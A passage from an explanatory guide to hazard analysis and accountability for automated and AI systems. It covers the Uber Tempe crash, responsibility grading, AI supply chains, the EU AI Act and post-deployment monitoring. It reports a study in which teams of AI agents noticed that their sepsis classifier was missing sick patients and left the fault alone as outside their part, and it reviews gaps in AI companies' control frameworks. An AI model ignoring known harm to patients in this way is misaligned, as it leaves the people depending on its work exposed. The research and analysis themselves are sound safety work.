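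There is good evidence that better control of the car could have prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid possible interference between radars. In a closed-course reconstruction, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

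Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is weaker evidence than the Volvo's own brakes that Uber could have prevented the death, because the brakes were already in the car, while Uber's engineers revised the software after learning what had gone wrong.

Several parties held some control, and the four conditions help to compare them:

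| | Goal | Available actions | Observation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Brake, steer or switch off the automation | An unobstructed view of a lit road, but almost no warning from the car | Trained on the system, but probably complacent about it |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Test safely, but without a company safety plan | Change the software, restore the Volvo's brakes, add a second operator | Cameras facing the operators, whose videos supervisors rarely reviewed | Knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but underestimated complacency |
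| Arizona's transportation department | Apply state rules that set few safety requirements for testing | Suspend testing if the governor directed it | No application to review before testing began | No expert group to assess test plans |

Only the operator could have saved Herzberg in the last few seconds, but Uber had many more opportunities to prevent the crash in the months before. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had sometimes met pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block. Uber trained operators to expect this but did not design the software to account for it. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

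Supervisors could have discovered the danger from the videos. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road. Uber would have had a chance to find out how its operators behaved if it had regularly watched such recordings, so it was largely responsible for not knowing.

The crash also shows that causing a harm is different from having control over it. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor. But in an STPA of Uber's testing, pedestrians would lie outside the system boundary, and the analyst would have to assume that some of them cross in dangerous places. The NTSB did not list the city of Tempe among the contributing factors, yet the city had some control over the hazard. After the crash, it replaced a decorative brick path on the median, which had looked like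 a walkway, with rocks.

The premises work fairly well in this case. Applying them identifies several parties that should answer, each for different decisions, but doesn't rank those parties. The NTSB ranked them, giving the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the further factors.

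Newsday (2023) reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually with no second employee in the car.

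The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. The authorities believed she was watching a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, an analyst would have to add Uber's messages to the possible causes of her distraction. The case ended in a plea, so the question was never settled at trial.

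### The nearest human as a crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the way blame can fall on a person like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". A summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

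A column in The Observer applies the term to the Uber operator, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the pilots of an Air France aircraft.

The term only partly fits the Tempe crash. Vasquez had a clear view, a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it. But she had no say over the software, the disabling of the Volvo's automatic braking or the number of people in the car. The NTSB found that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber left her to do this alone after removing the colleague who might have helped. She can fairly be blamed for looking away, even if it was unfair that she alone faced criminal charges.

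An accountability chain makes it harder to overlook the other parties, because Uber's decisions appear as control actions alongside the operator's. But a hazard analysis can also create a crumple zone. The constraint *the operator must watch the road at all times* is easy to write, but it moves the burden onto the person with the least power to change the design. The same is true of telling a tired physician to examine every infant before acting on an alarm.

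An analyst can use Leveson's ranking of scenarios to look for crumple zones. The ranking puts last the causes that only training and procedures can address. If most of the constraints fall on the operator and few on the people who designed or staffed the system, the team should go back and look for stronger controls.

### Investigating without blame

CAST is the STAMP method for investigating accidents. Leveson designed it to shift attention from who is to blame to how and why an accident happened, so that people can prevent another one.

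An investigator looking for a culprit tends to stop after finding one. In Tempe, that search could have ended with a driver looking at a phone. An investigator who asks why that was possible also finds that there was no second operator, that the videos went unwatched and that there was no safety plan. People also have less reason to hide what they know if their answers will not be used to punish them.

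The NTSB similarly does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages from the accident. That protection has limits. Vasquez told investigators that she was looking at the tablet used to control the system. The tablet's data did not support this, and she later faced criminal charges. Another operator in her position might hesitate to agree to an interview.

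Blame-free investigation conflicts little with accountability if accountability means explaining decisions and fixing what went wrong. The NTSB addressed recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state motor vehicle administrators. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, more than four years before the criminal case ended, it had put a second operator back in the car, begun monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

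The Uber case shows that an organisation can answer for an accident without a finding of guilt. It does not establish that investigation works better than blame, because Uber was also under heavy public pressure and had lost its permission to test in Arizona.

If accountability means punishment, it conflicts with accurate hazard analysis, because teams that expect managers to use the analysis against them have a reason to leave control actions out of the diagram, or to avoid being responsible for any. Yet a promise never to punish anyone would also protect a manager who knowingly hid a danger. An organisation can reduce the conflict by having different people make disciplinary decisions, using a separate standard of proof, though the people it interviews may not trust the separation.

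Rismani and colleagues mostly have the constructive use in mind. They suggest that an analysis could help a company decide which role is responsible for controlling each part of a system. In the storyboard case, for instance, feedback is missing between the data scientist and the responsible-AI analyst, so somebody should probably have to approve a dataset's quality before others use it. A company can make that change before anyone is harmed, when there is nobody to blame.

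### Grading responsibility after an incident

An accountability chain lists who could have acted, but not how much each contributed to the harm. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to calculate each contribution in groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that send one another commands. They designed it for use after an incident, when the vendor, the operator and the insurer may all dispute what happened.

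In Audita, every sender signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The messages go into a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. After an incident, the program first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of commands or omissions that would have averted the outcome if they had been different, and reruns the incident to check each one. The grade for such a set is

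responsibility = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

Here |X\*| is the number of items that must change to avert the outcome, and |W\*| is the number of other items that must stay at their actual values for the change to work. If a sender's messages belong to several such sets, the sender receives the highest grade among them.

Suppose two planning agents each order a robot arm to swing across an aisle, and the arm hits a worker. Cancelling one order would not have prevented the injury, because the other would still have moved the arm. An investigator who tested one order at a time would therefore have cleared both agents. Because both orders have to change, X\* has two members and W\* has none, and each agent gets 1 / (2 + 0), or one half.

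If the arm instead moves only when it receives both orders, cancelling either one saves the worker. Each order therefore forms a set of its own, and each agent gets a grade of 1 / (1 + 0), or 1. The grades add up to 2. Du and Chen stress that they are not shares of responsibility, so an insurer can't use them directly to divide a bill.

The formula lowers each agent's grade when more agents join in, even though none of them behaved any better. If ten agents had each sent a sufficient order, each would get only one tenth. An accountability chain would give all ten the same constraint. The formula also would not rank the parties in Tempe. If an attentive operator would have prevented the crash, and so would the Volvo's own brakes, then the operator's inattention and the decision to disable the brakes would each get a grade of one.

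Audita also separates causation from fault. It reports whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. If an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, Audita records the breach but does not attribute the harm to that agent. It classes an agent as involved but not culpable if the agent helped to cause the harm while following every rule.

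These verdicts depend on duties registered in advance. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. A hazard analysis could be a good source of those duties, since each safety constraint already specifies what a particular controller must do and which loss it helps to prevent.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

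- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. With commercial models that run on someone else's servers, they may have to settle for statistical evidence from repeated runs.
- All influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel. Audita cannot detect an instruction that someone gives in a corridor.
- Nobody steals a signing key, so a signature shows who really sent a message.

The assumption about the recorded channel would be hard to meet on a hospital ward, where physicians learn much of what they know from conversation and from looking at the infant. Du and Chen tested what happens when the assumption fails by moving 31 per cent of the coordination off the record. Audita then failed to detect some of the responsibility, but did not assign it to anyone else.

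In Du and Chen's tests on AI agents that solved mathematics problems together, between 95 and 98 per cent of the bad outcomes had two joint causes, an agent that made a mistake and another that should have caught it. The figure is high partly because Du and Chen had made the second agent responsible for combining the answers correctly. Still, a method that identifies only one cause would have missed the other in nearly every bad outcome.

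The test most relevant to blame used 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. Language models acting as judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Audita never named one. Its results on physical accidents come from simulations, not working robots, and Du and Chen intend its verdicts as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability. Audita also needs a definite moment at which the harm occurs, and there may never be one when a drug score leads doctors to turn away a few more patients each month.

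## When nobody clearly holds control, or several organisations share it

Audita and the accountability chain both need a party at the end of the trace, someone who sent a message or held a control action. Some traces end without one, and others end with several parties who each point to somebody else. Here are four ways this could happen with the sepsis alert, all invented:

| How the trace ends | Example | Remedy |
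|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the job | No one at the hospital decides when to switch off an alert that has started to miss cases | Name someone |
| Several people have the job, and each relies on the others | The data team and the developers both screen for implausible readings, and each goes easy because the other will catch them | Make one of them answer for the result |
| The person with the job lacks authority or information | A nurse has to report missed cases but can't open the alert's log | Supply what is missing, or move the job |
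| Another organisation holds the control | The company that makes the monitors changes how they average heart rate | Reach that company through a contract or the law |

The wrong remedy can do harm. A hospital that simply reminds the nurse to report missed cases has built a moral crumple zone.

### Jobs that nobody has

Analysts can use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for missing controllers before a system exists. Cody Fleming developed the method in an MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015). STPA works best on a fairly detailed design, whereas STECA needs only a *concept of operations*, a plain-language description of how people intend to run a system. Starting early is useful because the concept stage is when engineers make 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions that affect safety, according to a defence estimate cited in *Including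 Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015).

The analyst reads the description passage by passage and asks what each one is about. Is it a controller, a controlled process, a sensor that provides feedback, or an actuator that carries out commands? The analyst places each answer in a control loop, joins the loops into a control structure, and then makes three checks:

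- **Responsibilities.** Somebody must be responsible for preventing each hazard, and none of that person's other goals may conflict with doing so.
- **Completeness.** Every controller needs a goal, a way to act and feedback.
- **Coordination.** Controllers that share a process must not give it conflicting commands or hold inconsistent beliefs about it.

Fleming and Leveson tried this on a US plan for air traffic control, in which computers would work out each aircraft's path through space and time. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible both for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping each aircraft on its agreed path. These duties would conflict if another aircraft was in the way, because a command to return to the path would bring the two aircraft too close together. Fleming and Leveson therefore derived the constraint that separation must take precedence. An earlier, conventional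 analysis of the plan had listed "human error" as the cause of a controller's mistake, which doesn't help a designer prevent it.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to the published safety frameworks of AI companies. No company publishes a concept of operations, so they wrote one for a generic company. They drew on frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' risk reports and system cards (documents that describe a model and its tests), and laws in force. They then built a table of 21 control relationships, listing the controller, control action, controlled process and feedback channel for each.

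They found about 50 points at which the loops were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents give a good deal of detail about monitoring, code review and restrictions on what agents can do, and much less about who sets policy. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
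- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, 24 hours

The documents also describe rules that software enforces, such as sandboxes (closed environments in which agents run) and lists of permitted commands, without identifying who writes and updates the settings. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so it may be nobody's job to notice that permissions have gradually widened.

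Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but found no named counterpart who can narrow deployment. This is slightly too strong, because their table also lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. But no named person has the job of pulling back a model that is already in use and has begun to look unsafe, which is still a serious gap.

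The companies may have such people and not disclose them, as the researchers acknowledge. The composite may also make individual companies look better than their own documents would, since a control that only one company describes can fill a gap in the others' documents. Outsiders have most reason to complain about the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law requires them and the public might expect to be able to check who does them.

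The findings are best treated as questions for the companies. A company could answer most of them quickly, and where it had no answer, an analyst could write a constraint such as *a named officer must be able to withdraw a deployed model at any hour, and must have a named deputy.*

### When everyone relies on someone else

A system with more controllers is not necessarily better controlled. In the air traffic plan, both the air traffic controllers and an airline's dispatchers could negotiate a path with a flight crew, so one aircraft might receive two different paths. Fleming and Leveson suggested taking dispatchers out of the negotiation shortly before departure. Air traffic controllers could then no longer assume that somebody else had dealt with a conflict.

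Psychologists call the human version of this problem *diffusion of responsibility*. People who would help if they were alone often fail to do so in a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents do the same. One of their tasks happened to be building a sepsis classifier, though for intensive-care patients in general and from synthetic records.

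In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a project-manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 a patient. Staying within the budget meant treating no more than 14 people and missing at least half the cases. The task description stated that a missed case was fatal.

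With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's classifier caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished classifier on real task data, noticed that the classifier was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. An agent noticed the harm in only about 27 per cent of team runs, averaged across the models. Some agents noticed it but left it alone because the fault was outside their part of the work.

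Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the team. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Here are the average gains over an ordinary team for the arrangements they analysed most closely:

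| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Score for avoiding misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | +12 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points | +4 points |
| Team with a safety document | +15 points | +5 points |
| Team with a named safety lead | +26 points | +1.5 points |
| Team with both document and lead | +32 points | +8.5 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with the job of making the whole system safe and permission to change any file. The coders in the "everyone is responsible" version also had instructions to fix any problem they saw, wherever it came from, but they had no reason to think that the job would go undone if they did not do it. This suggests that a constraint in a hazard analysis should name one controller rather than begin with "the team must ensure".

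The results for the news task, in the right-hand column, are a reason not to rely on this too heavily. The agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation, and a safety lead alone made almost no difference. Testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent in the news task. Even the 84 per cent is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but could not assign the behaviour. The model that analysed the transcripts was also given each run's final score, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

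The agents' restraint was also partly reasonable. A coder that rewrites colleagues' work whenever it sees fit can cause accidents too, and developers train models to stay within their instructions. Naming a lead allows one agent to cross the boundaries while the others respect them. It is still unclear whether the same arrangement works for models from other companies or for mixed teams of people and agents.

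### Jobs without the means to do them

Naming someone in the control structure is not enough to prevent harm if that person can't act. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that many had been given questions about harm that they could not answer.

An engineer who worked on a body scanner had to complete an ethics assessment with questions about the wider product and business, and felt that answering them was overstepping. Another had to describe how securely the company stored a dataset, which only the IT department knew. A student building cancer-detection software had never seen the X-ray machine that produced the images, so better documentation of the dataset would not have helped much. At one company, software engineers often filled in the assessments. A user-experience researcher there thought it might be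 better for someone who talked to customers to fill them in, but did not see this as part of their own role.

These people fail the test of whether a controller could have acted. The engineer with the storage question had no way to observe the process, the student had a poor process model, and the person with the body scanner had no authority over the answers. If a company records all three as accountable actors, its chart will look complete even though the company has very little control.

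The engineers sometimes had more power than their job descriptions suggested. A client asked one team to track the movements of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The team disliked the project and kept putting it off until the client went away. The delay prevented a possible harm, but it was not a reliable safeguard, because another team might have been willing to do the work.

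### Always somebody else's part of the chain

The engineers also placed responsibility with other organisations. Most AI products are built through *AI supply chains*, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues) defines as networks of outsourced models, data and tooling. Software engineers have long built systems from modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. This makes large systems manageable, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also teaches developers to treat anything outside their module as someone else's concern.

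The engineers' views of who was responsible depended on their own position in the supply chain. One who built general-purpose tools compared the work to making the machinery that makes pipes, which a customer might turn into gun barrels. In the middle of the chain, an engineer who assembled a translation system from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for those parts, and thought the client who deployed the system was finally responsible. Close to the end users, a technical lead who made virtual-reality products for the defence industry was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the customers, but worried about depending on Facebook's headsets, which their own company could not control.

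Each view is understandable, but together they leave nobody responsible. They also understate what suppliers can do. One company offered its software both as a free open-source download and as a download that required an email address. An employee preferred the second because it let the company know who its users were and contact them. In a control structure, that choice about distribution would add a feedback channel.

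The interviews are four years old, the sample was small, and all but one participant identified as men. But the basic difficulty remains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues' term for how little companies can see beyond the partners they contract with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may not know about a risk in an AI system it uses. A supplier may keep the information confidential, may not know of the risk itself, or may have supplied a part that becomes dangerous only when combined with another company's.

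Widder and Nafus object to checklists that assume developers can see and control everything. They want developers to answer instead for how they deal with the people next to them in the supply chain, an idea they take from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. This is more realistic, and it fits a control structure, which divides a system into loops. But if a risk arises from the combined work of four companies, each could deal responsibly with its neighbours and still miss the risk.

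### Following one rejected application

Suppose a woman who spent two years caring for a parent applies for a job she could do well. The employer uses a tool to score applications. The tool gives hers a low score, and nobody reads it. The loss is a qualified applicant's fair chance at a job (L-1). The hazard is that the tool gives qualified people low scores because of a career break (H-1) [L-1].

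In this invented case, four organisations contributed:

| Organisation | What it controls | Unsafe control action [H-1] | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which career records it sells | Deletes records with long gaps because they look incomplete | Which products use its data |
| Model developer | How it trains and tests a general-purpose language model | Releases the model without checking how it treats career breaks | Most of the uses that customers find for the model |
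| Integrator | The instructions to the model, the scoring and the cut-off | Launches the tool without comparing applications that differ only in a career break | The training data |
| Employer | Whether to use the score, and whom to interview | Rejects everyone below the cut-off unread | How the tool arrives at a score |

This is an accumulated hazard spread over four companies, each of which could pass an audit of its own work. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about real hiring systems, in which each party can claim to comply with the rules while the combined system discriminates.

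The integrator is probably in the best position to prevent the harm. Without seeing any training data, it can write pairs of made-up applications that are identical except for a career break and compare their scores. Made-up applications also avoid a legal obstacle, since vendors may have no right to use real applicants' data. The employer can have somebody read a sample of the rejected applications. The model developer could retrain the model, but that is expensive, and the developer may never hear about the problem because the employer sends it no feedback.

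An analyst at the integrator would normally leave the data supplier outside the system boundary and assume the worst about its data. That assumption leads to the constraint that *the integrator must test the tool for the effect of career breaks, whatever its suppliers say about their data.* A contract can also extend the boundary a little. If the integrator is a large enough customer to insist on it, a clause that obliges a supplier to disclose what it deletes works as a control action. The hiring paper recommends that contracts also settle in advance who corrects bias in the training data, who corrects bias in the settings, and who pays.

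Dividing the blame would be much harder. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a similar chain of four companies and finds it difficult, under existing liability rules, to prove how much each contributed. It suggests using US law on cleaning up polluted sites as a model, in which each contributor pays a share and must provide the evidence if it disputes that share. The applicant would need a rule like this to get compensation, but an analyst can work to protect the next applicant without one, because all four constraints are worth having however the blame is divided.

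### Who has which duty under EU law

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. In the hiring case, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the integrator is the provider of the hiring tool, and the employer is its deployer. The data supplier usually has no role of its own under the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complicated than these roles.

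Recruitment is one of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable. This is the position in December 2026:

| Party | Duties that apply now | Duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
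|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | None |
| Integrator | Avoid prohibited practices; tell people when they are interacting with an AI system | Manage risks, check the quality of the data, test the tool |
| Employer | Avoid prohibited practices, such as reading emotions at work; support staff in learning about AI | Follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the tool |

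A developer whose model was on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties for medical devices and other regulated products, which could include a sepsis alert, start on 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties for it start will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The integrator could therefore launch the hiring tool now and, if it made no significant design changes later, avoid most of the duties that match its place in the control structure.

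The heaviest duties now in force fall on companies that develop general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties concerning *systemic risk*, which means large-scale harm, such as from help with building biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that follows the code's safety and security chapter must decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance, and must give these people adequate resources.

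Allocating responsibility in this way addresses the kind of gap that Carlucci and colleagues found, where a control action has no owner. Companies describe the allocation to the Commission's AI Office, so a regulator may know who holds a control even if no public document assigns it. But the code allocates responsibility only within one company, so it does not settle what the developer owes the integrator, or what either owes the applicant.

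### A new name on the same tool

When a company rebrands somebody else's system, legal duty and practical control can fall to different organisations. Suppose the employer belongs to a large group, licenses the hiring tool, and offers it to the rest of the group under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that rebrands a high-risk system becomes its provider. Once the postponed rules apply, the employer will have to answer for the tool's data, testing and risk management. But the control structure is unchanged, because the integrator still writes the instructions and sets the scoring, and the developer still trains the model.

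The law softens this in two ways. The original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* records. The parties can also agree to divide the obligations differently, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces the wording that allows this. The information lets the employer observe more, but the employer still can't correct a score without the integrator's help.

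*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes a register of AI systems in which being recorded as the owner of a deployed system would not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. This ties responsibility more closely to practical control, but the rejected applicant could have to find out which of four companies controlled which layer.

The EU's rule is defensible. A company that puts its name on a tool invites people to trust it, and the company has one powerful control action: it can refuse to launch the tool until the integrator has run the paired test. An analyst should record that control action and base the constraint on it. Requiring the employer to "ensure that the training data are unbiased" would give it a duty it cannot carry out.

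## Using the analysis to monitor a system after deployment

An employer that insists on a paired test before launching a hiring tool learns how the tool treated career breaks when it was tested. That result may no longer describe the tool six months later if the integrator has switched to a newer language model, or if managers have begun using the scores to choose staff for promotion.

Rismani and colleagues list monitoring for new hazards as one of the main benefits of PHASE. The guideline includes an instruction to keep the analysis up to date but no step for monitoring a system in use. Analysts can use a step from Leveson's work on aircraft, chemical plants and the space shuttle.

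### Watching the assumptions

Every safety constraint depends on assumptions about how people will build and use a system and the environment it will operate in. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes monitoring those assumptions, because some are wrong from the start and others become wrong later. A *leading indicator* is a warning sign that an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone must act to prevent an accident.

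Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that pilots would obey the device even if an air traffic controller told them something else. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after two lapses that could each have served as a warning. One airline was supposed to train its pilots to follow the device but had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. The Swiss control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty but had been breaking this rule at night for some time.

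Leveson wants each indicator written down with the assumption it tests, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. She also wants somebody in charge of the check and a stated trigger for the response. A presentation for the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) condenses the approach into four steps: identify vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and their assumptions, develop indicators, and plan future actions.

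Planning the response in advance matters because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found that alarms and the gas scrubber did not work properly, but the company never made sure the plant repaired them. When the plant turned off its refrigeration unit, someone also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound.

Collecting more data is not enough either. Leveson recounts that NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 measures a month just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the accident. She selects indicators by asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail, because estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. Boeing expected a certain battery problem on its 787 once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

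Nearly any assumption could plausibly fail, so this test alone would produce a very long list. Leveson reduces the work by ranking indicators according to hazard severity and dealing with most assumptions through design. For a new safety organisation at NASA, her group listed 250 risks, most of which did not need continual checking.

### One full row for the sepsis alert

The sepsis alert's constraint on missed cases rests partly on the assumption that the ward's monitors still process heart rate as they did when they recorded the training data. If the manufacturer changes the calculation, the alert may miss infants it would once have caught. A row for this assumption could look like this, with invented figures:

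| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety constraint | The alert must sound within a stated time in a stated share of sepsis cases [H-3] |
| Assumption | The monitors process heart rate as they did when they recorded the training data |
| Indicator | Average minute-to-minute variation in heart rate across the ward, compared with the training data |
| Time of check | Every night, and after every update to the monitors |
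| Threshold | A difference of more than 10 per cent on three nights in a row |
| Owner | The hospital's database manager, with a named deputy |
| Response | Tell physicians the same day not to rely on the alert, return it to shadow mode, and ask the developers to test it on the new readings |

The hospital should also count missed cases, but the count alone would be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the ward has two cases of sepsis a month and the alert normally catches 47 per cent of them, the lowest figure in the Dutch simulation. An alert that is working as usual will miss five cases in a row about 4 per cent of the time (0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04), so a cautious owner might wait for five consecutive misses before concluding that something had changed. That would take about two and a half months.

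The heart-rate comparison could give a warning after three nights, possibly before the alert had missed anyone. It could also give a false warning if the ward had several unusually sick infants. The database manager needs the authority to take the alert out of use, because otherwise the hospital will have created another job without giving the person the means to do it.

### Comparing events with the analysis

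An indicator tests an assumption that somebody has already written down, whereas *Active STPA* starts from what happens in operation. Silva Castilho (2019) developed the method in an MIT doctoral thesis of the same name for aviation, where airlines already collect flight data and voluntary reports from staff. Analysts compare these events with the existing STPA. If an event does not fit, they work out which assumption about people or surroundings was wrong and add a defence. Silva Castilho criticises most of aviation's current indicators as reactive, because they only register that a measurement has passed a limit.

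On the ward, a nurse might report that physicians have started looking at the alert's screen before deciding which infants to examine. No alarm has failed and no measurement has passed a limit. But if the analysis treats the alert as optional, the report shows that its silence has begun to steer the physicians' work. The hospital could then add the constraint that *physicians must examine every infant on a fixed schedule, whatever the screen shows.*

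Reading such reports takes time. Kusumoto and Lahoz (2024), in *Using Active STPA in Cybersecurity Data Analysis*, suggest that language-processing software could look for patterns in reports from IT staff. That could help a large organisation, but the organisation would then need indicators for the software too.

### An insulin pump with a learning controller

Monitoring is harder when the controller may change. In PHASE's insulin case, the controller is a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and reward) that sets the amount and timing of each dose. A pump delivers the insulin, and a sensor measures the patient's glucose and sends the reading to the agent. The two hazards are a dose that is larger than the patient needs at that moment and one that is smaller.

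Rismani and colleagues derived the 17 unsafe control actions for the working pump from four control actions, including the sensor's monitoring of glucose. STPA ordinarily treats a sensor reading as feedback and a wrong reading as a possible cause of an unsafe control action, so some of the 17 probably belong in step 4.

The control structure has no direct feedback from the patient to the agent or the pump, so the agent learns about the patient's condition only through the sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 3 millimoles per litre too high and the agent aims for a level of 6. The agent will keep the reading at 6 while the true level is 3, which is dangerously low. The patient may feel shaky and confused but can't tell the agent.

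If the agent also keeps learning at home, the error can enter its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose a dose. The agent would learn that large doses suit this patient, and might keep giving them for a while after someone replaced the sensor.

The analysts listed seven loss scenarios:

- poor design or training of the algorithm
- a badly designed reward
- wrong readings from a faulty sensor
- a broken sensor
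- a sensor that takes readings too often or too rarely
- damaged pump parts
- a pump that is out of tune with the agent's commands

Rismani and colleagues use the pump case to illustrate hazards that arise from adaptation, but no item on their list describes a policy that changes after the patient takes the pump home. They call the list an initial one. The system was still at the research stage, and they did not study how it would operate in practice.

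A monitoring plan for a finished product would have to fill that gap. The rows below are illustrations with invented thresholds, not clinical advice:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor shows the patient's true glucose level | Difference between the sensor and a finger-prick blood test | More than 20 per cent on two tests in a row | Patient or caregiver | Change to the backup dosing plan and replace the sensor |
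| The policy stays close to the one the developers tested | Doses the current policy would give on a fixed set of recorded days | Any dose more than 15 per cent above the tested policy's | Manufacturer | Restore the tested policy and ask the physician to review the change |
| The patient's needs stay within the range covered in training | Illness, pregnancy, a new medicine or a large change in weight | Any of these | Physician | Review the dose limits before the agent learns further |
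| Somebody will hear of symptoms the sensor misses | Time between a patient's call for help and a reply | Five minutes | Manufacturer's support team | Connect the patient to the on-call clinic |

The finger-prick test is useful because it doesn't depend on the sensor. An indicator calculated from the sensor's own readings would have missed the error in the example, because those readings looked perfect.

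The responses also differ from those for the microwave oven, which is safe once the power is off. Switching off the insulin pump would cause the other hazard, too small a dose, so the physician has to prepare a backup dosing plan before the patient goes home.

A more basic weakness of the policy check is that it shows only that the policy has changed. A physician still has to judge whether the change is good for the patient, because the agent is meant to fit doses to each patient as it learns, and a dose 15 per cent above the tested one may be an improvement.

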